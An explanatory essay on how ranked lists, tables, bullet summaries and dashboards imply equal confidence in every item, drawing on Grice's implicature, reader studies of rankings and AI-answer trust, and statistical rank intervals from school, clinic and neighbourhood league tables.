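# How ranked lists, tables and bullet summaries imply equal confidence in every item, and how to show the differences

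## What a list, table or dashboard implies about its contents

A structured answer is a reply laid out as separate items, which may be the entries in a ranked list, the cells of a table, the bullets of a summary, or the figures on a dashboard (a single screen of charts and key numbers). Reference books, consumer guides and business plans have long used these formats, and AI assistants now produce them constantly, often without being asked. They appeal partly because the items all look alike, which makes them quick to compare, but the evidence for them is rarely as uniform. One item may rest on a dozen measurements and the next on a guess. Their identical form can still create *implied uniform confidence*, the impression that both are equally well supported.

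Suppose someone asks an assistant which air purifier clears smoke from a bedroom fastest, and gets this answer:

1. Product A: 12 minutes
2. Product B: 14 minutes
3. Product C: 15 minutes
4. Product D: 17 minutes
5. Product E: 20 minutes

The products and numbers are imaginary. Four laboratories measured A independently, and their results agree. One laboratory tested B once. The figure for C comes from the seller's page. Nobody has measured D, so the assistant inferred its time from the fan size of a similar model. The figure for E is a guess. The five lines don't show the user any of these differences.

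### The claims a format makes without stating them

Each line states only a product's time, but the layout implies several other things. Including E implies that it is an air purifier, still on sale and suitable for a bedroom. The numbering implies that the order is right. Separate positions also imply that neighbours differ meaningfully, but B might beat C by a single second, in which case the order would be correct but useless to a buyer. Stopping at five implies that nothing important is missing, so the user does not look for product F, which the assistant left out because it never found the page. Because the lines all look the same, they also imply that all five entries are equally well grounded.

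These claims can fail one at a time, but a weak item can also damage its neighbours. If E really takes 10 minutes, E belongs at the top and every other product moves down a place. So four laboratory tests do not secure first place for A. They secure A's 12 minutes, while its position depends partly on the guess about E. A ranking of five items settles ten pairwise comparisons, and each comparison is only as good as the worse-supported of its two members. (Statisticians can express the consequence as a rank interval, the range of positions an item could hold given the uncertainty in the data.)

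Other formats make a slightly different set of claims.

| Implied claim | Ranked list | Table | Bullet summary | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item belongs | Yes | Yes, for rows and columns | Yes | Yes: each figure is worth watching |
| The order is right | Yes | Only if sorted | Not by convention | Loosely, through size and placement |
| Neighbours differ | Yes, in rank | Where the cells differ | Only as separate points | Where the figures differ |
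| Nothing important is missing | Yes, down to the cut-off | Yes, most of all when every cell is full | Yes: these are the main points | Yes, for whatever it monitors |
| All items are equally well grounded | Yes | Yes, especially down one column | Yes | Yes, and equally up to date |

Published conventions support the row on order. Microsoft's style guide for technical writers reserves numbered lists for steps and prioritised items, such as a top ten, and bullets for things that have something in common but need no particular order. *Lists*, a chapter of a business-writing textbook from Wisconsin Pressbooks, makes the same distinction. *Heuristics for Supporting Cooperative Dashboard Design* (Setlur, Correll and colleagues, 2023) recommends a clear reading order and making some charts stand out more than others, so a designer who follows this advice ranks the contents, though without numbers.

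Microsoft's *Tables* tells writers to keep entries parallel and brief, and never to leave a cell blank but to put "Not applicable" or "None" in it. "None" means that something is absent, and "Not applicable" means that the question does not arise. Neither means that the answer is unknown, so a writer who has found no noise measurement for product D and follows the rule literally has no honest entry to use and some incentive to find a number.

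The bottom row of the table has no style guide behind it. It needs an argument.

### Why identical form carries a message

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the classic account of how people convey things they do not say. He called these unstated messages implicatures. In his account, hearers presume that a speaker is cooperating by contributing what the conversation needs at that point. He spelled this out in maxims under the headings of quantity, quality, relation and manner. Quality includes the rule "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Manner concerns how a speaker puts things, and includes "Be orderly." When a remark fits the maxims only if we assume the speaker also believes something else, the hearer concludes that the speaker believes it. For example, a stranded driver who is told that there is a garage round the corner assumes it may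 well be open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless.

The same reasoning applies to the fifth line of the purifier list, where the assistant has written that E takes 20 minutes. The user has no reason to think the assistant has dropped the ordinary standards of a helpful reply, and those standards require adequate evidence for that figure. The assistant has done nothing to discourage the user from thinking it has such evidence, so the user concludes that the evidence exists.

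That leads the user to infer that each line has *adequate* support. The inference that all the lines have *equal* support comes from the maxim of manner, which work on diagrams helps explain. *Avoiding Unwanted Conversational Implicatures in Text and Graphics* (Marks and Reiter, 1990) describes two programs, one that wrote text and one that drew network diagrams, both designed to avoid unwanted implicatures. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) discusses their examples. One diagram of a computer's disk system shows every component and connection correctly but draws a single queue with a different pen width. Viewers expect regularity, so they assume the odd queue is special. Another diagram makes the opposite mistake by arranging its symbols in order of size, although the parts of the machine have no such order. Oberlander proposes splitting Grice's rule on orderliness in two, so that a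 contribution should be as orderly as its purpose requires and no more orderly than that. Five identically formatted lines break the second half of the rule when the evidence behind them differs greatly.

Grice also gives an example of what speakers normally do when they lack the evidence to be specific. Asked where a friend lives, a man answers "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the questioner needs, so the questioner infers that the man does not know the town. The vague wording signals the limit of his knowledge. A writer filling in a list with a slot for minutes can't be vague in this way, because the slot requires a number, and 20 looks as precise as 12 even if one of them is a rough guess.

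An implicature can be false even when everything the speaker said is true because, as Grice puts it, it comes from the way of putting the thing. All five times could turn out correct, E's by luck, and the suggestion that they are equally well grounded would still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists misleading without lying among the uses of implicature, and a writer can also do this by accident. A speaker can cancel an implicature with a few words. Oberlander's example is the note "Not to scale" on a drawing. "Only A and B have independent tests" would do the same for the purifiers.

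Grice's definition depends on what the speaker thinks, but readers make the inference themselves and only have to presume cooperation. It therefore makes little practical difference that a dashboard doesn't think and that it is unclear at best whether a language model does. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies Grice's maxims to explanations by AI systems, drawing on the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and should follow the rules of conversation. Setlur and colleagues do something similar for dashboards. Their 39 design heuristics include disclosing where the data came from and giving adequate evidence that the dashboard is truthful, and they want closing summaries to show how strong the evidence is for each insight. The heuristics were refined with practitioners and then tried out by 52 students, but this work did not measure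 what readers infer from a dashboard.

### The reply that a list only organises

A technical writer could fairly object that this reads too much into a layout. Microsoft's style guide requires list items to have a consistent structure, so a writer who follows it did not choose to make the items look alike, and a reader who knows the rule can infer nothing from the similarity. Grice's theory partly supports the objection, because an implicature of manner depends on the speaker having had another way to say the same thing. Readers also don't conclude from a shopping list that its items are equally well evidenced.

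Shaw, Brown and Bromiley argue in *Strategic Stories*, a 1998 article about planning at 3M, that a list can convey only three relationships: sequence, priority and membership of a set. None of these indicates how strong the evidence for an item is. Lists also leave out how their items affect one another. Their example is a plan with three bullets: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30%, and launch ten new products a year. Market share might bring the profits that pay for the new products, new products might bring both of the others, or a windfall might buy them. The plan doesn't specify which, so each reader fills in an explanation.

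Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a linguistic account of how the parts of a text relate, supports the same conclusion. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* distinguishes List, which is meant to show the reader that the items are comparable, from Joint, which has no intended effect. Evidence is a separate relation, in which one passage increases the reader's belief in another. Under these definitions, the purifier list is a List with no Evidence, so it presents the products as comparable in kind but implies nothing about how well anyone has tested them.

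The reply is right about grammar, and it weakens the inference from adequate evidence for each item to equal evidence for all of them. But the maxim of quality still applies. Anyone who writes "Product E: 20 minutes", in a list or in a paragraph, is making an assertion and implies some basis for it. The shopping list is harmless because it contains no assertions. The house rule doesn't force the writer to omit the evidence either. "12 minutes (four tests)" and "20 minutes (guess)" are parallel in structure, so leaving the brackets out was a choice.

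Some institutions have rules for what an unqualified statement means. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) says that scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. By that standard, the unqualified guess about E is presented as one of the best-established findings.

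A somewhat weaker claim than the one in the table's bottom row still holds. A uniform format implies that every item meets the same minimum standard, but does not show how far each one exceeds it. Experiments are needed to determine whether readers also take the items as equally solid. Implying that every item meets the standard is already misleading for E, which meets none.

### Support, confidence, calibration and discrimination

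So far, "well grounded" has meant two things. *Support* is the amount and quality of the evidence behind an item, and how directly that evidence bears on what the item says. *Confidence* is the stated or implied probability that the item is correct. They often rise together, but one can rise without the other.

Hill (2019) compares two urns. An observer has drawn a ball from the first urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. The observer has only a small sample from the second. The sensible probability that the next ball is black may be one half for both urns, but far more evidence supports that figure for the first. The amount of evidence affects how far each probability shifts after another draw. If the small sample is two draws, one of them black, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, puts the chance of black at (black draws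 + 1) / (all draws + 2), which is one half for each urn. After one more black ball from each, the estimate rises to 3/5 for the second urn and to about 0.5000005 for the first.

Hill takes the point from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *The Weight of Arguments* (1921, reissued 2012) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from its weight. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability. If a second laboratory tests product B and gets 19 minutes, the user knows more about B but should be less sure of the 14. Keynes was uncertain how important weight is and thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases, so it may not be possible to put all support on one scale.

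The climate guidance deliberately separates support from probability, though its vocabulary can be confusing. Mastrandrea and colleagues use "confidence" for a verbal grade, from very low to very high, of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. This is close to support as defined above, and they warn against reading it as a probability. They express probabilities on a separate scale of likelihood, where "likely" means at least 66%. They also say that "about as likely as not", their term for 33 to 66%, should not be used to mean that nobody knows, a mistake that is easy to make with the second urn.

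A set of confidence figures can be good in two ways. It has good *calibration* if each stated confidence matches the share of items at that confidence that prove correct, so about 80 of 100 items marked "80%" should be right. It has good *discrimination* if correct items get higher confidence than incorrect ones. An assistant can have either without the other. If 80% of its items are correct and it writes "80%" beside every one, its calibration is perfect but it has no discrimination, and the user still cannot tell A from E. If it writes "60%" beside every correct item and "50%" beside every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor, because all the items marked "60%" are right and none of those marked "50%" are.

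### Ten bullets at 90%

Even honest, even support has a consequence that readers of a summary may not expect. Take ten bullets, each with a 90% chance of being true, and suppose that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are true is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If a summary has ten bullets, each independently 90% likely to be true, it has about a 65% chance of containing at least one false statement and about a 26% chance of containing two or more. For the whole list to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, each bullet would have to be about 99% likely to be true.

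If ten bullets are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the bullets all come from one document and are either all true or all false. If the errors somehow never coincided, so that exactly one bullet was always wrong, it would be zero.

If instead five of the bullets are 99% likely to be true and the other five 81%, the average is still 90%, and the chance that all ten are true barely changes, from 35% to 33%. The expected number of errors is still one, but the weak bullets account for 0.95 of it and the strong ones for 0.05. A reader who knew which five were weak could check only those, correct any errors, and raise the chance of an error-free list to 95%. If all the bullets look the same, the reader has to check all ten, or pick five at random and expect to catch half the errors.

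## How readers interpret ranks, rows and bullets

Whether readers see a need to check the items in a list depends on what they think its layout means, and only studies of readers can settle that. Three claims are easily confused but need different evidence. The first is that a rank changes what people choose, the second is that a well-structured answer earns more trust overall, and the third is that a uniform layout leads readers to think the items are equally well supported. Implied uniform confidence depends on the third. For example, someone could pick the top product without trusting the list much, or trust the list a good deal while suspecting that its last two lines are padding.

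### Ranks and choices

The evidence on ranks is the strongest, and some of it comes from real hospital admissions. The magazine US News & World Report publishes the top 40 to 50 American hospitals in each of a range of specialties, and prints a continuous quality score beside each rank. Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, examined whether patients follow the rank. He used records of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from California and a sample of hospitals in other states. This gave him 446 observations, each covering one specialty at one hospital in one year. His basic model was

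$$\log(\text{patients}_{jt}) = \beta \cdot \text{rank}_{j,t-1} + \alpha_j + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{jt},$$

where $j$ is a specialty at a particular hospital and $t$ is the year. The term $\alpha_j$ absorbs anything permanently different about that department, $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes common to all departments in a year, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is what remains unexplained. Pope reversed the ranks so that a higher number means a better position.

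Pope found that moving up one place brought a department 0.88% more non-emergency patients, with a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. The average department treated 120 such patients in the half-year he studied, so one place brought about one extra patient. This effect is small, but departments moved by more than five places in an average year. Pope estimates that the rankings redirected about 1,800 patients in his sample and, if the sample is representative, more than 15,000 Medicare patients nationally between 1993 and 2004.

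A hospital that opens a new cancer wing might gain both rank and patients, and the patients might be responding to the wing. Pope therefore looked at emergency patients, who have little chance to choose a hospital, and found no significant effect. He also tested the rank that the magazine would publish after the patients had chosen. Its estimated effect was less than half that of the rank already in print, and he could not distinguish it from zero. When he controlled for the quality score itself, the effect of one place was 1.01%, slightly larger than before, so patients (or the doctors who refer them) seem to respond to the position as well as the score.

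This last control covers a hospital's own score but not its rivals' scores. A hospital whose score hasn't changed can still lose a place because a competitor improved, and a patient who then prefers the competitor is responding sensibly to quality. Such responses could account for some of the 1.01%.

The magazine said that reputation, mortality and a set of other measures each made up a third of the score. Pope also found that in the 2000 rankings, reputation among surveyed doctors explained over 95% of the variation in scores, and mortality less than 1%. Patients were choosing hospitals partly by a rank that depended on much narrower evidence than the magazine described, and they could not have seen this from the rank itself.

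A ranking can change people's choices even when it adds no information. *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021), a release from the American Psychological Association, describes an experiment by Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick using six restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. One group saw ratings for food, service and overall quality. Another saw the same ratings plus a ranking from first to sixth, which they knew was based only on the overall ratings. The restaurant with the best overall rating got 30% of the choices without the ranking and 42% with it. Chun and Larrick found the same pattern for gyms, drain cleaners and job candidates, in experiments with more than 3,600 online participants altogether. It persisted even when the labels ran from #3 to #8. One possible reason is that participants spent more time reading about the top option, so they learned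 less about what was good in the others.

Readers also see gaps that the data may not contain. In six studies, Isaac and Schindler (2014), in *The Top-Ten Effect*, found that consumers mentally divide long ranked lists into groups at round numbers, such as the top 10 or top 25, and exaggerate the difference between neighbouring items on either side of a boundary. A rise from 11th to 10th therefore impresses people more than a rise from 10th to 9th, even though the second move takes an item into single digits. If an assistant ranks twelve air purifiers, the tenth and eleventh will probably look further apart than the ninth and tenth, regardless of their test results.

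The length of a list also affects how people judge the items on it. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* (2026) describes experiments by Jackie Silverman, Uri Barnea and Alice Moon in which people preferred an option ranked third out of 12 to one ranked sixth out of 24, although both are a quarter of the way down. People with managerial experience did this when evaluating job candidates, as did participants choosing a real pen. But *Revisiting The Psychology Of Rankings* (Isaac, 2024) reports a study in which a longer list helped an item whose rank stayed the same. People who saw the first 20 films in IMDb's top 250 rated *The Godfather*, which was second, higher than people who saw only the first three. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes ten experiments on this effect and adds that people perceived smaller differences between items on longer lists.

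These results fit together if readers judge an item mainly by its position and correct only partly for the length of the list they see. A reader who ignored length would rate *The Godfather* the same in both cases, while one who corrected fully would be indifferent between third of 12 and sixth of 24. In the film study, participants had no reason to correct at all, because the researchers told everyone that the full list had 250 films. For the purifiers, the gap readers perceive between A and B may depend on how many products the assistant lists below them, which is unrelated to how many laboratories tested either one.

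People's preference for the shorter list weakened when they saw percentiles or when the researchers prompted them to consider how many options an item had beaten.

All these studies measure how good people think an item is, or whether they choose it, but not how well supported they think its position is. A reader who sees a real gap between 10th and 11th place may be assuming that somebody measured both carefully, as we would expect if ranked lists imply equal confidence in every item. But the same reader might doubt the whole ranking and use it anyway because they have nothing better. Choosing the top restaurant makes sense even if it is only slightly more likely than the others to be the best.

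Isaac reports that, in his own research, a brand's claim to a high rank generally worked better when it named the list maker, as long as consumers knew the source and found it reasonably credible. So people care where a ranking comes from, but a reader who trusts the list maker may never ask whether the evidence for fourth place is as good as the evidence for first.

### Whether a scientific look persuades

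Tables and charts might also persuade people simply by looking scientific. In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) reported that people thought a drug was more effective when a graph or formula accompanied its description, even if it added no information. According to The Journalist's Resource, the first experiment had 61 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read about a medicine that supposedly strengthened the immune response.

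In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen tried and failed to replicate the study. As their title suggests, a chart may instead inform people. A reader who believes a result more because a chart made it easier to understand has not made a mistake, so an experiment on this question has to separate persuasion from comprehension.

Wansink's record is a further reason for caution. According to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, several of his papers had been retracted for problems such as duplicated material or unreliable data, though *Blinded with science* was not among them at that point. The failed replication matters more because it tested this particular effect. It doesn't prove that charts never persuade by their looks, but it leaves little reason to assume that graphing a guess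 makes people believe it. Even a robust effect would have shown only that people believed more in a single drug, not whether a table makes its weak cells look as reliable as its strong ones.

### Structure and trust in AI answers

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, write that users find well-structured and fluent AI outputs more trustworthy regardless of whether they are accurate. They did not test this, but cite a 2023 article, *ChatGPT: A trusted source?*, without giving its design, sample or effect size. They also do not separate structure from fluency, although a well-structured table may consist entirely of fragments. They cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for the related claim that coherent language and a confident tone lead users to overestimate reliability. That claim is about wording, so it does not show what happens when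 only the layout changes.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used such systems, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they did not. Some of these self-reports are inconsistent, since certain participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. One participant reported checking answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear. A reader who did the same would miss the guess about product E on the purifier list.

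*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested detail and stated confidence, two features that often accompany structure. The 304 participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how far they believed factual claims or agreed with statements of opinion. They rated each statement before and after reading an AI response about it. The slider could not rest at 50%, so participants had to take a side. The responses had high or low detail and low, medium or high confidence, and every participant saw all six combinations.

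Participants' beliefs changed most overall when the AI gave detailed responses with medium confidence. Highly confident responses also shifted participants' sliders but led fewer of them to switch sides. In surprisingly many trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

A "detailed" response in this experiment had more citations, facts and statistics, so readers who found it more convincing may have been reasonable. To measure the effect of layout, an experiment has to present the same evidence in each layout.

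In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models edit six LinkedIn posts, using four prompts. On average, the edits increased the number of words by 42%, paragraphs by 92% and line breaks by 64%. The 214 participants each rated one original post and three edited ones on five-point scales, without knowing that AI had edited any of them.

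The edits made almost no difference on average. Edited posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 points higher for transparency (−0.113 to 0.139), so any average benefit is unlikely to exceed about an eighth of a point. One of the three transparency questions asked whether it was clear what the post's information was based on, which is close to asking about support. When asked directly, 61% of participants agreed that formatting had influenced their judgements, which would have suggested a larger effect.

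This is evidence against a large, general effect of tidier presentation, but it does not isolate the effect of format. The edits changed the wording as well as the layout, so two effects could have cancelled out. The prompts also differed. One asked the model only to refine the text, while another told it to insert an idea that the human author had not supplied. Posts with the inserted idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.24 points higher for transparency than posts that were only refined, although neither group differed reliably from the originals.

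The case that structure raises overall trust is therefore weaker than people usually suggest. Structure might still raise trust in AI answers, because turning a paragraph into a table is a much bigger change than breaking up a LinkedIn post.

### How to test whether support looks equal

None of the studies above asked readers to judge how well supported each item in an answer was, so they offer no direct evidence that a uniform layout makes items look equally well supported. Grice's account of conversation makes this effect plausible, and a fairly simple experiment could test for it.

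The researchers would start with ten claims whose evidence they know. Several independent sources would support some of the claims, a single source would support others, and the rest would be guesses. Different groups of readers would then see the same ten sentences in the same order, either as a paragraph, as bullets or as the rows of a table. Another group would see each claim alone, to show how much people's ratings vary without a shared layout. (A numbered ranking would need its own comparison, with a paragraph that states the order in words, because the numbers add a claim.)

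Everyone would rate how likely each claim is to be correct, on a slider like the one Wu and colleagues used. They would also rate how much evidence they think supports it. Both questions are necessary because the answers can differ, as with the two urns.

The main outcome would be the spread of each reader's ratings, for example their standard deviation. Here are invented ratings from two readers of a shorter, five-item answer:

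| Format | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 66 | 18.5 |
| Bullets | 68 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 1.4 |

Both readers trust the answer equally on average, so a study of overall trust would find no difference between them. But the reader of the paragraph has a good idea which items to check, while the reader of the bullets has almost none. The same data can separately test whether structure raises overall trust, which would raise the mean, and whether it makes support look equal, which would shrink the spread of trust across items.

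Someone who moves the sliders at random will produce a wide spread, so the researchers would also have to check whether readers gave higher ratings to the better-supported claims. This again measures discrimination, but in the reader's judgements instead of the assistant's.

The rating form could distort the result, because ten sliders in a column are also a uniform list. It would be better to keep the answer on screen and highlight one claim at a time, in random order. Asking about every claim may also prompt readers to look for differences they would otherwise have missed, so the researchers could first let each reader look up the evidence for any three claims and record whether they choose the ones that are guesses.

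The sample would not have to be enormous. Suppose that the standard deviation varies from reader to reader by about 8 points, and the researchers want to detect an average difference of 2 points between two formats. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting it gives

$$n \approx 16 \left(\frac{8}{2}\right)^2 = 256$$

readers per group. With the paragraph, the bullets, the table and the claims shown alone, that makes about 1,000 people. The 8 points are only an assumption, which a pilot study would have to replace.

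An experiment that isolates the effect of layout must use identical sentences in the paragraph and the list, but people rarely write the two that way. A paragraph has room for phrases such as "one laboratory found" or "probably", which a writer may cut to make a bullet short. If the experiment removes these phrases from every version, readers of the paragraph lose most of what would have helped them tell the items apart. If it keeps them in every version, the bullets are more informative than many real ones.

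Running both versions, one with the qualifying phrases and one without, would solve this but double the number of readers needed. If the spread is narrower for bullets than for the paragraph even without the phrases, layout alone makes support look more even. If the difference appears only when the phrases are present, readers probably pay less attention to them in a list. If layout makes no difference in either version but removing the phrases narrows the spread in both layouts, bullets do no harm by themselves. A writer could then fix much of the problem by restoring the few words, such as "one test" or "guess", that disappeared when the paragraph became a list.

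## Checking whether the order of a ranked list is supported

A numbered list could include a note on how certain each item's position is. Statisticians have developed methods for writing such notes for league tables, which rank schools, hospitals or universities by some measure of performance. These methods work for any list whose items have scores with known margins of error. Most AI answers give neither, so checking their order has to start with a cruder method, which is to ask the same question again.

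### What league tables can support

In the 1990s the British government published schools' exam results every year, and the press turned them into rankings. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, examined how many of the differences between schools were too large to be chance. Their main example covered 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. It compared results at A-level, the exams that pupils in England take at about 18, after adjusting for how well the same pupils had done in earlier exams. A school enters only a few dozen pupils a year, and another intake of similar pupils would have produced a somewhat different average. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore drew an interval around each school's result, scaled so that two schools differ significantly only if their intervals do not overlap. (Ordinary 95% intervals are too wide for this purpose,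 because two of them can overlap even when the difference is significant.)

In a random sample of 75 institutions, the intervals overlapped for about two-thirds of all possible pairs. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that a ranking could help identify schools at the extremes for further study, but could not justify a judgment about any particular school. Changes over time were even harder to rank. Among schools in one local authority, they could not distinguish any school's change between 1993 and 1994 from any other's.

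Fertility clinics seem a more promising case for ranking, because their success rates differ widely. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied 52 British clinics whose adjusted live birth rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment cycle. They drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from a bell curve centred on its reported rate, ranked the clinics by these draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each clinic's rank interval was the middle 95% of its simulated ranks.

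They could confidently place only five clinics in the top quarter and one, King's College Hospital, in the bottom quarter. King's had a rate of 8.6% from 1,453 cycles. Withington Hospital had the lowest rate, 4.9%, but its 147 cycles were too few to place it in the bottom quarter with confidence. Even with 1,315 cycles, Bourne Hall Clinic, which ranked 25th from the bottom, had an interval from 15th to 36th because so many clinics had similar rates. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places in a year after its rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, which was within the range of chance.

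A *funnel plot* deals with the effect of size by leaving ranks out. It shows each institution as a point, with its size on the horizontal axis and its average performance on the vertical axis, and adds bands around the overall average. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2015), in *Funnel plots for visualizing uncertainty in the research performance of institutions*, define the bands as

$$\bar{y} \pm z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

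where $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, $s$ is the standard deviation among individual researchers and $n_j$ is the number of researchers at institution $j$. Setting $z = 2$ gives bands of about 95%, and $z = 3$ gives bands of about 99.7%. The bands for a university with 25 researchers are twice as wide as those for one with 100. This is also why small institutions tend to crowd both ends of a ranking, since a few unusually good or bad results can move their averages a long way. The choice of display matters in practice: Godavitarne and Robertson, in a guide to funnel plots for clinicians, cite a study in which a league table led to more hospital units being flagged for investigation than was necessary.

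Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2016), in *From rankings to funnel plots*, applied the method to Italian universities in nine scientific disciplines. A university's research productivity was distinguishable from the average for its discipline in only 18% of 376 cases. The share was 11.5% where a university had 100 professors or fewer in the discipline, and 68% where it had more than 300. A small faculty has to be further from the average than a large one for the difference to be detectable, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that small faculties are closer to average.

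Funnel plots also compare each institution with the average rather than with other institutions, which limits their use for checking the order of a list. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter saw little justification for judging schools against the average. Two schools can each be indistinguishable from the average and still differ clearly from each other, and a parent choosing between them needs to know that.

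### Counting clear winners and losers

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) builds rank intervals by comparing each item with the others. It illustrates the method by ranking five American commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local labour market, by how well children from poorer families do as adults. The estimates are 0.608 for Linton, 0.443 for Gordon, 0.433 for Trenton, 0.413 for Jordan and 0.331 for Albany.

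1. Calculate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four.
2. Put an interval around each difference, making the intervals wide enough that there is a 95% chance that *all four* contain the true differences.
3. Count the rivals that are clearly better, meaning that the whole interval favours them, and the rivals that are clearly worse.
4. Start Trenton's range of ranks just below the clearly better rivals and end it just above the clearly worse ones.

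With $p$ items, of which $B$ are clearly better than the item in question and $W$ are clearly worse, the possible ranks are

$$B + 1,\; \dots,\; p - W.$$

Linton is clearly better than Trenton, and Albany is clearly worse. Gordon's estimate is too close to Trenton's to tell which is better, and Jordan's is too imprecise, with a standard error five times Trenton's. Trenton could therefore rank anywhere from second to fourth.

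The intervals have to hold jointly because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of comparisons, as it does with the number of bullets in a summary. Giving ranges for every item at once requires intervals for every pair. A list of five has 10 pairs and a list of 50 has 1,225, so each interval has to be wider in the longer list, and a smaller share of the differences will be clear.

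Mogstad and colleagues show that intervals made by simulating ranks, as Marshall and Spiegelhalter did, can fail when items are nearly tied. Suppose that 100 clinics of equal size have almost identical true success rates. Their order in any year then depends on luck, and the top clinic's result will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the average. A simulation starts from that lucky result, so it gives the clinic an interval of roughly 1st to 35th, although its true rank could be anything up to 100th. Counting how many clinics are clearly better or worse than each one avoids this error, because hardly any would be clearly different and nearly every range would be 1 to 100. Some of the intervals for the real fertility clinics may therefore be too narrow, which would make that league table even less reliable than it appeared.

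Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to reading scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and to several rankings of American neighbourhoods.

| Ranking | What the 95% ranges allow |
|---|---|
| 36 countries, PISA reading | Estonia (first) 1–6; Korea (fifth) 1–12; Mexico and Colombia (last two) 35–36 |
| 50 largest commuting zones, all children | San Francisco (first) 1–4; Charlotte (last) 48–50 |
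| The same 50, estimated from families that moved | Seattle (first) 1–44; Cleveland (third) 1–50 |
| All 741 commuting zones | Top or bottom half rarely certain, except for many zones in the Great Plains (high) and the Southeast (low) |
| 397 small districts in and around Seattle | The lowest-ranked could belong in the top third, and the highest-ranked in the bottom third |

The PISA ranking held up fairly well. Only seven countries could be among the true top three in reading, and only five among the bottom three. The neighbourhood rankings became less informative as the areas became smaller and more numerous, and as the estimates came closer to what a family would want to know, which is the effect of the place itself. Estimates for all children are precise, but they mix this effect with differences in the kind of family that chooses to live there. Estimates based on children who moved at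 different ages come closer to isolating the effect of the place, but they are much noisier. When the 50 zones are ranked by these noisier estimates, any of them could be among the top five.

An experiment called Creating Moves to Opportunity used such a ranking to help low-income families move to districts of Seattle and the surrounding county whose estimates were in roughly the top third. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who produced the estimates, argued that true differences between districts are large compared with the noise. Mogstad and colleagues replied that the estimate for a particular district can be imprecise even when noise is low on average.

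Both sides may be right, because they defend different uses of the ranking. Sending many families to districts with higher estimates could raise their children's incomes on average, even if nobody could promise any one family that its new district belongs in the top third. Similarly, someone choosing from a list can sensibly pick the top item without being sure it is the best.

### Five scores, two tiers

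A simpler version of the method needs only a calculator. Suppose that five products have scores of 8.4, 8.1, 7.9, 6.0 and 5.8, and that each score has an independent standard error of 0.4. The standard error of the difference between any two is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.566.$$

Five products make ten pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a standard safeguard when making several comparisons, divides the acceptable 5% risk of error by ten, which leaves 0.5% for each pair. At that level a difference has to exceed 2.81 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is

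$$2.81 \times 0.566 \approx 1.59.$$

Any two products whose scores differ by less than 1.59 are too close to put in order.

| Product | Score | Clearly better rivals | Clearly worse rivals | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.4 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Q | 8.1 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| R | 7.9 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| S | 6.0 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |
| T | 5.8 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

The smallest gap between an item in {P, Q, R} and an item in {S, T} is 1.9, between R and S. The largest gap within either group is 0.5, between P and R. The data therefore support dividing the items into these two tiers, but not ordering the items within each tier. They support six of the ten pairwise comparisons implied by the original ranking.

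Products in the same tier may still differ. P's true score could be almost 1.9 points higher than Q's, or about 1.3 points lower. More tests might well show which product scores higher.

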